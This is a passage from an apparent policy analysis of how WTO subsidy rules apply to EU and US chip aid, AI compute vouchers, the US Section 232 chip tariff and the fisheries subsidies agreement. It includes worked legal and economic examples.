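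Subsidies may increase production at some companies and mainly change its location at others. In July 2026, the Commission approved German aid for four more projects. It found that without support, Element 3-5, Vishay and KLA would not invest in the EU, and KETEK, which makes specialised detector chips, would not invest at all. KETEK's new output would therefore exist only because of the subsidy. The other three might have built similar plants elsewhere, in which case the aid mainly changes where they produce.

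### Approvals and cancellations

These approvals are the 15th to 18th under the 2022 policy, according to the European Commission's *Commission approves €659 million German State aid for four new semiconductor facilities*. Total approved aid is now nearly €15 billion, about a third of it for the Dresden factory.

| Project | Approval | Aid |
|---|---|---|
| STMicroelectronics and GlobalFoundries, France | April 2023 | €2.9 billion |
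| TSMC and partners, Dresden | August 2024 | €5 billion |
| Infineon, Dresden | February 2025 | €920 million |
| QuantumDiamonds, Munich (testing equipment) | June 2026 | €76 million |
| Element 3-5 (silicon carbide wafers) | July 2026 | €353 million |
| Vishay (power chips) | July 2026 | €214 million |
| KLA (measuring equipment) | July 2026 | €74 million |
| KETEK (detector chips) | July 2026 | €18 million |

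The European Commission (2025) reports that Infineon's grant covers 26 percent of a €3.5 billion investment. That is roughly half the share that TSMC and its partners receive. The newer approvals are smaller, and several go to companies that supply chip factories. Vishay and KLA are American, so the United States has a reason not to challenge their grants, much as Korea has little reason to challenge American grants to Samsung.

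Intel paused its plans for factories in Magdeburg and Poland in 2024, as Silicon UK's *EU Approves Germany’s €920m Aid For Infineon Plant* notes, and abandoned both in July 2025. Magdeburg was the largest planned project. Intel had expected to spend about €30 billion there and receive about €10 billion from Germany, twice the Dresden grant.

In 2023, the EU aimed to raise its share of world chip production to 20 percent by 2030. European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) puts the share below 10 percent and says the 2023 Act focused too much on huge factories and too little on design, packaging, materials and demand. But the Commission's figure of less than 10 percent counts only the revenue of companies headquartered in the EU. On that measure, the EU's share could change little even if the EU paid half the cost of a factory led by TSMC.

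### What Chips Act 2.0 would change

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published on 3 June, would replace the 2023 Act. It would extend first-of-a-kind status to more of the supply chain, including materials, circuit boards and some chip design. A project could qualify even if Europe already has a similar innovation, provided the project is needed to reduce excessive dependence on imports. The Commission would have to consider the risk of overcapacity, which the EU blames on Chinese subsidies.

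The proposal also creates "strategic projects", which must involve more than one member state and strengthen important parts of the European chip industry. The top priority is a factory for advanced chips, including AI chips, that would take orders from outside customers. Pilot production could begin between 2030 and 2033.

Much of the funding depends on the next EU budget, which starts in 2028. When the Commission awards EU money itself, state aid control generally does not apply, because the aid does not come from a member state. The SCM Agreement still applies, because a grant from the EU is a financial contribution just as a national grant is. More central funding would therefore remove the EU's own check on some chip subsidies while leaving them just as open to challenge at the WTO.

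Chips Act 2.0 is not yet law, as the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must still agree on a final text. Parliament's industry committee is responsible for the proposal there (European Parliament Research, *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)*, 2026). The European Committee of the Regions, the EU's advisory assembly of local and regional authorities, called for simpler procedures in an opinion adopted on 2 December 2026 (*Chips Act 2.0*).

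### A preference for certain suppliers

Global Trade Alert (2026) lists a "local content incentive" among three measures in the proposal that it considers likely to harm foreign companies. The proposal's text only partly supports this description. In the version published by the Council of the EU, Article 8 directs the Commission and member states to encourage the use of chips designed or made in the EU. It lists meetings between buyers and chipmakers, joint planning and pilot projects as ways to do this. None of these is a local content subsidy unless public money depends on using European chips.

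The conditions in Articles 14 and 16 are riskier. A company that wants its project recognised would have to show that its supply chain will reduce dependence on "non-domestic undertakings". It would also have to report where its essential machines and wafers come from, and whether it needs foreign suppliers for technical reasons. If these conditions required a company to buy European machines to receive a grant, the grant would be a prohibited subsidy.

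But the proposal defines a "domestic" company by who owns and controls it, and the definition extends beyond Europe. It includes companies from countries that have a free trade agreement, a customs union or a chip partnership with the EU, or that have signed the WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement. The signatories include the United States, Japan, Korea and Taiwan, but not China. A chipmaker in Dresden could therefore import a machine from a Japanese company and count the supplier as domestic, but could not count a Chinese-owned company that made the machine in Germany.

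The condition thus does not, on its face, require domestic goods over imported ones. China would have a better claim of discrimination under Article I of the GATT. Chinese-owned suppliers make most of their machines in China, so a rule based on ownership would in practice disadvantage Chinese machines relative to Japanese ones. The 2000 ruling on Canada's car duties is a poor precedent against the CHIPS Act but fits this situation much better. The GATT's exemption for subsidies to domestic producers would probably not help the EU, because the rule would discriminate against the machines that chipmakers buy. The GATT has an exception for free trade areas, but none for countries that have merely signed a non-binding chip partnership.

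### Chips in public purchases

Article 30 of the proposal would let public buyers of critical equipment ask bidders to name the suppliers of the chips inside it and state what share of those suppliers is domestic. Buyers could set requirements based on the answers, but these must be "ancillary and non-decisive in the award of the contract" and respect the EU's international commitments. Agence Europe, a news service on EU affairs, describes the proposal more strongly, reporting that it will create preferential access for "Made in Europe" chips in public procurement.

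It is unclear how this would work, because a requirement that is never decisive never changes who wins and so has little effect. The Commission could later make the supplier declaration compulsory for particular equipment. Buyers could then refuse to apply this requirement if, for example, it would raise the cost by more than 25 percent.

Procurement rules would cover most of this. The GATT's national treatment rule exempts goods that governments buy for their own use, and the procurement agreement protects only its signatories, whose companies already count as domestic. China is not a signatory, so it has few rights here. The EU has a better claim to the GATT exemption than India had in the solar-cell case, because a hospital that buys a scanner also receives the chips inside. However, WTO tribunals have not settled whether the exemption covers components.

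A public purchase can also be a subsidy if the government pays too much. Suppose a suitable scanner costs €1 million, and a hospital pays €1.1 million for an equivalent one because it contains European chips. The extra €100,000 could be a benefit that depends on using domestic goods, and therefore a local content subsidy.

Article 32 would extend beyond public buyers by letting the Commission require companies to buy chips from more than one source if an industry such as carmaking faces serious supply risks. The Commission's guidance would recommend at least one domestic supplier. A binding order to use a domestic supplier would involve neither a subsidy nor a public purchase, so the procurement exemption would not protect it from a national treatment claim.

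### "Made in EU" and the Industrial Accelerator Act

On 4 March 2026, the Commission proposed the Industrial Accelerator Act, a broader law to strengthen European manufacturing and cut its emissions. It would attach "Made in EU" conditions to some public purchasing and public support. China objected in April 2026. Because these conditions concern where companies make goods, they are closer to the American domestic content bonus than to the ownership test in Chips Act 2.0.

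The legality of a preference for EU-made goods depends on what the public money pays for. A city that buys European buses for its own use can rely on procurement rules. A government that pays private companies €5,000 for each EU-made delivery van they buy is subsidising the use of domestic goods. Paying the van factory directly would be safer, provided the factory could choose its suppliers freely. Accepting goods from some trading partners as well would weaken a claim that the payment is a local content subsidy, but countries left out could still complain of discrimination under Article I of the GATT.

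The EU would have trouble defending such a payment on grounds of public morals, because it sided with China against that defence in the clean-energy case. It also could not block a ruling in China's favour under the substitute appeal arrangement.

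## Public support for AI computing power

The chip programmes of the United States, China and the EU subsidise factories that make goods, so the SCM Agreement applies to them. Much public support for AI instead pays for the use of chips. Governments subsidise time on rented processors, exempt data centres from taxes and help build large public computers. Rented computing time is a service, and WTO law has almost no rules on subsidies for services. The goods rules still matter where the support depends on which chips and servers a data centre buys.

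### What the services agreement covers

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) took effect in 1995, together with the SCM Agreement. In Article XV, members accept that subsidies can distort trade in services and promise to negotiate rules on them, but they have never agreed on any. Until they do, a member that considers itself harmed by a subsidy may ask for talks, and the subsidising member must give the request "sympathetic consideration". The GATS bans no type of subsidy outright and has no equivalent of a serious prejudice claim. Countervailing duties don't help either, because customs officers do not collect duty on computing time rented over the internet.

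Article XVII partly fills the gap by requiring each member to treat foreign services and suppliers no worse than its own. This rule applies only in the sectors a member has listed in its schedule of commitments, and is subject to any limits it wrote there. The WTO's guidelines for these schedules confirm that the rule covers subsidies. A government may therefore subsidise computing as heavily as it likes, provided it does not discriminate against foreign suppliers where it has promised equal treatment.

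Most WTO members' schedules of services commitments follow a United Nations classification from 1991. Its heading for data processing includes "time-sharing", which meant selling time on a mainframe to several customers and describes rented AI compute quite well. The United States, the EU and China all made commitments on data processing. However, China regulates cloud computing as a telecommunications service, for which its commitments are narrower, so the outcome of a case could depend on which classification applies.

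In its schedule, the EU reserved the right to give subsidies only to companies established in the EU, and made no commitments on research and development subsidies. In its own, China reserved its existing subsidies for audiovisual, aviation and medical services, but none for computing.

Suppose Norland gives its AI companies vouchers for computing time and has made a full commitment on data processing. If the vouchers are valid only at data centres owned by Norland's citizens, they discriminate against a Westmark company with a data centre in Norland, and Westmark can bring a WTO case. If they are valid at every data centre in Norland, that company has no complaint. It is less clear whether a supplier that serves Norland from a data centre in Westmark could complain. Under the guidelines, a member need not extend equal treatment to suppliers located abroad, but the voucher goes to a customer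 in Norland, who would lose the benefit by buying from Westmark.

### How far the rules reach actual programmes

| Support | Amount | Reach of WTO rules |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centres | $928 million in fiscal 2023 | Very little, because owners and servers of any origin can qualify |
| Beijing's compute vouchers | 100 million yuan a year ($14 million) | GATS, if they exclude foreign suppliers |
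| Shenzhen's compute vouchers | 500 million yuan a year ($70 million) | The same |
| EU AI gigafactories | €20 billion planned | Little, unless they must use European chips |
| India's AI programme, including subsidised processors | 104 billion rupees over five years ($1.25 billion) | Very little |
| Reported Chinese power discounts for domestic chips | Up to half the electricity bill | SCM Agreement, as a local content subsidy |

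More than 30 American states exempt data centres from sales tax on equipment. In Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, an operator normally has to invest at least $150 million and create 50 jobs to qualify. At a tax rate of 6 percent, it saves $60 million on $1 billion of servers, and saves again when it replaces them a few years later. Texas expected its exemption to cost about $1 billion in fiscal 2025.

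Such an exemption passes the first three steps of the subsidy test because the state gives up revenue, the operator pays less than it otherwise would, and only data centres qualify. But a complainant would still have to show harm to a competing product, and the operator sells a service. The exemption is not a local content subsidy because it covers imported servers, and it does not breach the GATS because foreign-owned operators can claim it.

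A federal tax rule is even harder to challenge under WTO subsidy rules. Since 2025, American companies have again been able to deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year they buy it. For a company that pays 21 percent tax and discounts future money at 8 percent a year, deducting $1 billion at once instead of in five equal annual parts is worth about $29 million. Data-centre operators benefit greatly because they buy so much equipment, but the rule applies to nearly every industry, so it is probably not specific.

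Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, report that Beijing subsidises up to 30 percent of a company's computing costs and Shenzhen up to 50 percent. At those rates, Beijing's budget is enough to support at least 333 million yuan of computing a year, and Shenzhen's at least 1 billion. Shanghai and Chengdu have similar programmes. A foreign government could object if a city refused subsidy vouchers to customers of a foreign-owned data centre, but few such centres exist because China lets foreign cloud companies operate mainly through Chinese partners.

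The EU runs "AI Factories", which give companies and researchers access to public supercomputers. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five much larger gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced AI processors. The Cloud and AI Development Act, part of the same package as Chips Act 2.0, is meant to increase demand for advanced AI chips by expanding data centres across the EU. The Commission's proposal for Chips Act 2.0 links the gigafactories to the aim of designing and making AI chips in Europe.

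The main legal risk for the European programmes is that support could be tied to buying European chips. The EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced chips, so a gigafactory built now has to import its processors. If European factories later make suitable ones and the EU requires subsidised data centres to buy them, the support will become a local content subsidy. A preference for European cloud companies would instead raise a question under the GATS, although its equal-treatment rule exempts services that governments buy for their own use.

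India's programme pays up to 40 percent of the cost of computing time for researchers, students and start-ups, who rent processors from private Indian data centres. By late 2025, more than 38,000 processors were available at about 65 rupees (75 cents) an hour each. Renting 64 of them for 30 days costs a research group about $35,000, compared with about $115,000 at a commercial price of $2.50 an hour. University research has little direct effect on trade, and the programme increases demand for imported chips, so foreign chipmakers have little reason to object.

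In April 2024, Japan offered five companies up to 72.5 billion yen to build AI computing capacity. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) cites the Japanese and European programmes as reasons to ask who ends up with the money. It models a subsidy for each unit of AI use that a business buys. The developer of the AI model can respond by raising its fee or making the model harder to adapt. If the government pays 20 cents per unit and the developer raises its fee by 15 cents, the business keeps 5 cents. If the developer is foreign, most of the subsidy then leaves the country that pays it.

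### Cheaper electricity for Chinese chips

In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese AI chips. Data centres with foreign chips, such as Nvidia's, did not qualify. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and the provinces do not appear to have published the terms.

If the report is accurate, these discounts are the clearest breach among the compute programmes. Article 3 of the SCM Agreement bans local content subsidies whether the recipient makes goods or sells a service, even if the condition is unwritten and officials only apply it in practice. A complainant would still need evidence, such as electricity bills from similar data centres that use different chips. It would also have to show that a public body supplied the electricity or paid for the discount, which should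 be easier if the discount came from a provincial government or a state-owned grid company than if it came from a private battery maker.

The discount also has to offset the higher electricity use of Chinese chips, which, according to the same report, need 30 to 50 percent more electricity than Nvidia's H20 for the same work. A 100-megawatt data centre that runs all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, which cost 438 million yuan at 0.5 yuan each. With chips that use 40 percent more electricity, the same work costs 613 million yuan at the full price, which is 175 million more, and 307 million at half price, which is 131 million less.

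China could reply that American export controls keep the best foreign chips out of its data centres anyway. That argument would matter in a case about lost sales, but Article 3 prohibits the condition itself, whether or not sales are lost. Still, it would be awkward for the United States to complain that China discourages purchases of chips whose export the United States restricts.

### The American tariff on AI chips

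In January 2026, the United States used Section 232, its law on imports and national security, to impose a 25 percent tariff on some advanced AI chips and on equipment that contains them. According to President Trump's proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), the country consumes about a quarter of the world's chips but fully makes only about 10 percent of those it needs.

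The tariff applies only if a chip falls within one of two bands for computing performance and memory speed. The performance measure is:

total processing performance = 2 × *M* × *b*

Here *M* is how many trillion multiply-and-add operations the chip can perform each second, and *b* is the length in bits of the numbers it multiplies. Manufacturers usually count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so the speed they advertise is 2 × *M*. Nvidia advertises about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second for its H200, which gives a score of about 15,800. The table applies the test to four chips, using the makers' published specifications.

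| Chip | Processing performance | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | Inside a band? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes (14,000–17,500 and 4,500–5,000) |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes (20,800–21,100 and 5,800–6,200) |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act* names the same two chips, the H200 and the MI325X, as examples of what the tariff covers. This tariff is not charged on the newer, faster B200.

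Even an H200 is exempt if the importer will use it in a US data centre, which the proclamation defines as a site that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. Six other uses are exempt as well:

- repairs and replacements in the United States;
- research and development;
- start-ups, a term that covers most companies with annual revenue below about $1.2 billion;
- consumer products such as gaming computers;
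- civil industry, such as factory robots;
- the public sector.

A large bank that imports $20 million of H200 servers for its own 5-megawatt computer room could therefore owe $5 million, while the owner of a 200-megawatt AI data centre owes nothing on the same servers.

Because it has so many exemptions, the tariff mainly affects chips that pass through the United States. *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, an analysis by the law firm White & Case, describes it as a tariff on products "not intended for use in the United States". A month earlier, Trump had said Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent. The proclamation also rules out the refund that importers often get under US customs law when they re-export goods, so the duty still applies to chips that go on to China.

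### Is the exemption a subsidy?

An exemption from a tariff is a financial contribution if the government gives up revenue that is "otherwise due". In a 2000 ruling on American tax breaks for exporters, the WTO's Appellate Body held that what is "otherwise due" depends on the member's own rules. The proclamation sets a rate of 25 percent for the listed chips and then excludes data centres, so on its face the United States gives up revenue.

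The United States could argue that if nearly all domestic uses are exempt, paying no duty is the rule for chips that stay in the country, and the tariff on chips in transit is the exception. Under later rulings, panels should compare taxpayers in similar situations and look at how a tax system is organised, which gives this argument some support. The argument is weaker for the 100-megawatt threshold, because the bank and the large data centre both use their chips in the United States.

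The United States has also promised other WTO members, under the Information Technology Agreement, not to charge duty on computers and most chips. The exemption therefore gives data centres the duty-free treatment that the United States had agreed to give everybody. That promise makes the tariff itself easy to challenge, unless the security exception excuses it. But the exemption probably still counts as forgone revenue, because that is measured against the duty that current American law imposes.

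Even if the exemption is a subsidy, a foreign government would struggle to win a case against it. The exemption encourages the use of imported chips, whereas a local content subsidy encourages the use of domestic goods. Its recipients sell computing services, so their foreign competitors cannot show that it harmed a competing product.

### What the exemption is worth

Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026 and collected little of the tariff on them. A 25 percent duty on all of them would have come to $35.8 billion. That is an upper limit, because the import total includes equipment outside the two bands. The table shows how the duty changes with the share of imports inside the bands.

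| Share of imports inside the bands | Duty avoided in six months | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.7 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 10% | $3.6 billion | $7.2 billion |
| 100% | $35.8 billion | $71.6 billion |

The true share is not public. It is probably small, because by 2026 the largest American data centres were mostly buying chips newer than the H200. The narrow bands probably did more to keep the tariff off these imports than the data-centre exemption, which Hsiao credits. Without that exemption, some of the remaining imports would have qualified under another one, and some buyers would have switched to a chip outside the bands.

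The exemption would become far more valuable if the United States imposed a tariff on all chips and servers. *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), by the technology industry association CCIA, estimates that a 25 percent tariff would raise the cost of building a data centre by 15.6 percent, or $1.56 billion for a $10 billion data centre. This implies that chips and servers make up about 62 percent of the cost.

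CCIA also estimates that the tariff would endanger $900 billion of American data-centre investment from 2027 to 2031, or $180 billion a year, along with 474,000 jobs. In June it had put the annual loss at $90 billion. It attributes the increase to larger investment plans, a later period and newer economic data. CCIA lobbies for technology companies that would pay the tariff, so its estimate deserves caution. A delayed data centre is also a smaller loss than a cancelled one, but the June version counted projects that companies would delay or move abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*.

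### Relief for companies that build in America

The January proclamation describes a possible second phase, with a broader chip tariff and a "tariff offset program" for companies that invest in American chip production. The closest precedent is the WTO's 2000 ruling on cars in Canada, in a case brought by Japan and the EU.

Canada normally charged a duty of 6.1 percent on imported cars. It let certain manufacturers import cars duty-free if they made cars in Canada, kept a set ratio of production to sales there, and added a minimum amount of value there. The Appellate Body held that the exemption was a subsidy because Canada gave up duty it would otherwise have collected.

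The ratio made the duty exemption a prohibited export subsidy. Some companies had to produce as much in Canada as they sold there. If such a company made $1 billion of cars and sold them all in Canada, it could import none duty-free. To import $500 million of cars duty-free for sale in Canada, it had to export $500 million of its Canadian production. Other companies had a lower ratio, such as 75 to 100, and could import some cars duty-free without exporting, but exporting still let them import more.

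The exemption favoured cars from certain countries because Canada had closed the list of eligible companies, and those companies imported mainly from their own foreign affiliates. The requirement to add value in Canada breached national treatment. The Appellate Body said a local content subsidy could exist in fact as well as in law, but did not decide whether this requirement created one, because the panel had not examined how the requirement worked in practice.

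| Question | Canada's car exemption | Planned American relief |
|---|---|---|
| Does the government forgo revenue? | Yes | Yes, if the broad tariff becomes the normal rate |
| Does it depend on exports? | Yes, because of the ratio | Only if the formula rewards exports |
| Does it depend on local goods? | Undecided under the SCM Agreement | Not if chipmakers can choose their suppliers |
| Does it favour some countries' goods? | Yes | Probably |

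The result would depend on the formula. Under a January 2026 trade deal, a Taiwanese company that builds a chip factory in the United States may import 2.5 times the planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties during construction, and 1.5 times the new capacity afterwards. If TSMC builds capacity for 100,000 wafers a year, it can import the equivalent of 250,000 a year during construction. At a hypothetical price of $15,000 a wafer and a 25 percent tariff, TSMC could save at most $938 million a year. Exporting American-made wafers does not increase the allowance, so this formula avoids the mistake in Canada's ratio. A formula that compared a company's American production with its American sales would repeat it.

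Tariff relief for chip buyers would be more likely to break WTO subsidy rules than relief for chipmakers. If a laptop company could import one chip duty-free for each American chip it bought, the exemption would depend on using domestic goods and would almost certainly be prohibited.

The allowance for Taiwanese companies is also open to challenge under Article I of the GATT unless the United States gives other countries' companies the same terms. A programme open to every investor would be easier to defend than Canada's closed list. In practice it would still favour chips from Taiwan and Korea, because their companies have invested the most in American factories and would import from their plants at home. Chinese chipmakers would be unlikely to qualify, because the United States is unlikely to let them build factories on its soil.

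*US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the industry analyst Xiang Ligang, who doubts that tariffs can outweigh higher American costs and shortages of skilled workers. He is partly right, as even TSMC says a lack of construction workers is slowing its Arizona project. But a tariff exemption worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year would still give a company a strong reason to start building. Xiang also expects little direct effect on Chinese chipmakers, because the United States relies mainly on export controls to restrain them.

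### Where the tariff stands

The second phase does not appear to have begun by early December 2026, and the data-centre exemption remains in force. The Commerce Department was due to report on chips for data centres by 1 July, so that the president could decide whether to change the tariff. Stan notes that the report had not appeared by 27 August, and on 23 October CCIA described the exemption as under review.

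In August, the administration was considering a tariff on laptops, game consoles and data-centre servers, and might drop the exemption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on 2 September that companies producing in the United States would pay no duty and others should expect tariffs (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026). Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* says the relief covers companies that "commit to" American manufacturing. If a commitment is enough, a company could import duty-free during the years it takes to build a factory.

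In August, the United States set a 15 percent tariff on polysilicon, the raw material of silicon wafers and solar cells. The tariff applies from 4 December 2026, but chip-related companies that invest in the United States can get exemptions (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan sees limited chip impact from new US polysilicon tariff*).

CCIA had also asked for an exemption from the planned Section 301 tariffs on excess production, arguing that there is a shortage of AI equipment, not a surplus. The November proposal largely grants this request. 안 notes that IT equipment would be exempt regardless of its use, so importers would not have to prove that a server is going to a data centre.

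### When a compute subsidy repays its cost

Qian and colleagues model when a compute subsidy is worth its cost. They assume that one AI provider serves two competing companies, such as makers of legal assistants. Each company prepares its own data and pays the provider to adapt a general AI model to that data, a step called fine-tuning. The more data a company uses, the better its product becomes.

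If a company uses an amount *V* of data, fine-tuning costs the provider *c*_F × *V*² in computing, and preparing the data costs the company *c*_V × *V*². The government pays a share *x* of the computing cost. The provider sets its prices first, then the companies choose how much data to use, and then they set prices for their customers. A subsidy lowers the provider's cost and its fine-tuning price, so the companies use more data and consumers get better products.

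Consumers always gain, but the gain has to exceed what the government pays:

net benefit = *CS*′ − *CS* − *x* × *c*_F × (*V*₁′² + *V*₂′²)

*CS* is consumer surplus, the difference between what customers are willing to pay and what they actually pay. *CS*′ is the surplus with the subsidy, and *V*₁′ and *V*₂′ are the amounts of data the two companies then use. Qian and colleagues prove that the net benefit can be positive only if *c*_F + 2*c*_V is below a threshold. If either cost is high, the companies add little data even with the subsidy, and consumers gain less than taxpayers spend.

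The threshold is complicated when the companies compete, but it equals 1 in the limiting case where neither affects the other's sales. The table uses this limiting case and sets *c*_V to 0.3, the general model's quality to 1, and the unit of money to $100 million.

| Computing cost *c*_F | Subsidy rate | Gain to consumers | Cost to the government | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | $16 million | $13 million | $3 million |
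| 0.2 | 30% | $60 million | $52 million | $8 million |
| 0.2 | 50% | $128 million | $125 million | $3 million |
| 0.2 | 60% | $179 million | $185 million | −$6 million |
| 0.5 | 30% | $27 million | $37 million | −$10 million |

In the first four rows, *c*_F + 2*c*_V is 0.8, and a moderate subsidy repays its cost. Above a rate of about 54 percent, the companies use so much data that the subsidy costs more than it gains. In the last row, the sum is 1.1, and no subsidy rate would recover the cost. Qian and colleagues find the same pattern when the companies compete. They conclude that cheaper computing can make a wasteful subsidy worthwhile, although it also helps companies manage without a subsidy.

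These results do not show whether Shenzhen's 50 percent is too high, because nobody has measured the two costs for its companies. The model's net benefit excludes company profits, which a subsidy can raise, and the economic cost of raising taxes. The model covers fine-tuning, not the much larger job of training a new general model. Its subsidy goes to the AI provider, while a voucher goes to the provider's customers.

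### Public money and private investment

At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest roughly $650 billion that year, mostly in data centres and their equipment. The EU's €20 billion for gigafactories, about $23 billion, equals 13 days of that spending. India's five-year programme equals about 17 hours of it, and a year of Shenzhen's vouchers equals about one hour.

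This imbalance would weaken most claims that public money caused a rival's losses, even if the GATS allowed such claims. A company that invests more than $100 billion a year of its own money would probably have built most of its data centres without a subsidy. Public money can matter much more to a university or small company that could not otherwise afford the processors.

Unlike the voucher programmes, tax relief grows with private investment. If $200 billion of equipment a year went to states that waive a 6 percent sales tax, the relief would be worth $12 billion a year, far more than any of the voucher programmes. Exempting data centres from a broad chip tariff could be worth even more, up to $71.6 billion a year at the import levels of early 2026. That is nearly twice what the CHIPS Act set aside for factories over its whole life.

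## How the fisheries agreement bans subsidies that harm a shared resource

Much public support for AI computing falls outside WTO subsidy rules because no foreign producer can show lost sales. The Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, in force since 15 September 2025, does not require such proof. It prohibits three kinds of support for fishing at sea because they endanger fish stocks. WTO members began negotiating in 2001. In 2022 they adopted the rules they could agree on and postponed a broader ban on subsidies that lead to oversized fleets.

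### How a subsidy depletes a shared stock

A boat that catches a tonne of fish leaves less for every other boat, but its owner pays only the boat's own costs. Economists often describe this with the Gordon–Schaefer model, in which a stock grows each year by:

growth = *r* × *X* × (1 − *X*/*K*)

Here *X* is the size of the stock, *K* is the size it would reach without fishing, and *r* is its growth rate when it is small. Growth is highest when the stock is half of *K*. Catching an amount equal to that growth gives the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that fleets can take year after year.

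If nobody limits fishing, boats keep joining the fishery until a day's catch only just covers a day's costs:

*p* × *q* × *X* = *c* − *s*

Here *p* is the price of a tonne of fish, *q* is the share of the stock that one boat catches in a day, *c* is the cost of a day at sea, and *s* is the subsidy. A larger subsidy therefore leads to a smaller stock. The table assumes an unfished stock of 1 million tonnes, a growth rate of 0.4, a price of $2,000 a tonne, a daily catch of 0.001 percent of the stock, and a cost of $12,000 per day at sea.

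| Fuel subsidy per boat per day | Stock in the long run | Days at sea per year, all boats | Yearly catch | Yearly cost to taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 tonnes | 16,000 | 96,000 tonnes | 0 |
| $4,000 | 400,000 tonnes | 24,000 | 96,000 tonnes | $96 million |
| $6,000 | 300,000 tonnes | 28,000 | 84,000 tonnes | $168 million |

The $4,000 subsidy increases fishing by half but adds nothing to the long-run catch. Catches rise at first, while the boats run down the stock, and then fall back. If Norland pays this subsidy and Westmark's boats fish the same stock without one, a Westmark boat catches $8,000 of fish on a day that costs $12,000. Westmark's fleet has to leave the fishery, even if the two countries never sell fish in the same market.

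If a government sets and enforces a catch limit, however, the subsidy mainly raises the fleet's profits, and the stock is safe. The case for an international ban is also weaker where a stock stays in one country's waters and only that country's boats fish it, because most of the damage falls on the country that pays the subsidy.

A rule of this kind suits fisheries because scientists can estimate how many tonnes of fish a stock can sustainably yield. But the estimates require surveys and catch records, and many of the world's stocks have not been assessed. According to a WTO factsheet (2026), 35.5 percent of stocks were overfished in 2021, compared with 10 percent in 1974.

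The usual estimate of harmful fishing subsidies, $22.2 billion a year, comes from a 2019 study by Sumaila and colleagues, cited in Irschlinger and Tipping's guide to the treaty, *The WTO Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies* (2023). The study put all government support for fishing in 2018 at $35.4 billion and counted as harmful the types that tend to increase fishing capacity. Much of this harmful support is for fuel and equipment, according to Mongabay's *Talks to reduce funding for overfishing remain stalled at WTO meeting* (2026), which lists China, the EU, the United States, South Korea and Japan as the biggest spenders. The study's method does not measure damage to fish stocks, so a fuel subsidy counts as harmful even where a strict catch limit makes it harmless. The total is much larger than the amount the agreement bans, because most of these types of subsidy remain legal in most fisheries.

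### The three bans

The *Protocol amending the Marrakesh Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* (British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2023) relies heavily on regional fisheries bodies, through which governments jointly manage certain fish in certain waters.

| | Illegal fishing (Article 3) | Overfished stocks (Article 4) | Unregulated high seas (Article 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
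| What triggers the ban | A finding that a vessel or its operator fished illegally or helped others to | Official recognition that the stock is overfished | Fishing outside all national waters and outside the remit of any regional body |
| Who makes the finding | The coastal state, the state where the vessel is registered, or a regional body | The coastal state or a regional body | No finding needed |
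| Exceptions | No WTO cases for two years against developing countries over fishing in their own waters | The same, and subsidies where the government is acting to rebuild the stock | Disaster relief |

Under the agreement, illegal fishing includes unreported and unregulated fishing, such as hiding part of a catch. Before a coastal state's finding can trigger the ban, the state must tell the vessel's home country and, if known, the subsidising government about the investigation, let them supply information, and report the outcome. The subsidising government then decides how long the ban lasts, but it must last at least as long as the penalty or the vessel's place on a regional blacklist, whichever is longer. If a court suspends a trawler's licence for two years and a regional body blacklists it for five, the trawler can receive no subsidy for at least five years. A country that only suspects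 a ship in one of its ports of illegal fishing can pass its evidence to the subsidising government, which must consider it but may decide to do nothing.

No government has to investigate illegal fishing. Irschlinger and Tipping report that the regional blacklists together contained only about 335 vessels in February 2023.

The coastal state or regional body must use the "best scientific evidence available to it" when deciding whether a stock is overfished. Article 4 sets no measure for that decision, and a footnote lets governments choose reference points other than maximum sustainable yield for rebuilding a stock, to suit the data they have. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2023), an American foundation, describes a stricter rule than the treaty's, writing that the state or body must also use maximum sustainable yield as its measure.

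The high-seas ban depends on species as well as place. If the regional body for an area manages only tuna, a government may subsidise tuna fishing there but not squid fishing. Irschlinger and Tipping explain that this is because no state can regulate the high seas alone, so without a regional body nobody can keep the fishing sustainable. Disaster relief is exempt if it is temporary, stays within the affected area and does no more than restore the fleet to its earlier size, but an economic crisis does not count as a disaster.

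Article 5 also requires governments to take "special care" when they subsidise vessels registered abroad or fishing for stocks of unknown status. It does not define the term, so a breach would be hard to prove.

### A fuel subsidy on an overfished stock

Suppose Norland pays its trawlers $4,000 a day for fuel, and the stock they fish has shrunk to 400,000 tonnes, as in the model. The payment is specific because only fishing companies receive it. A fuel tax cut for every industry would probably fall outside the fisheries agreement, even if the trawlers saved just as much.

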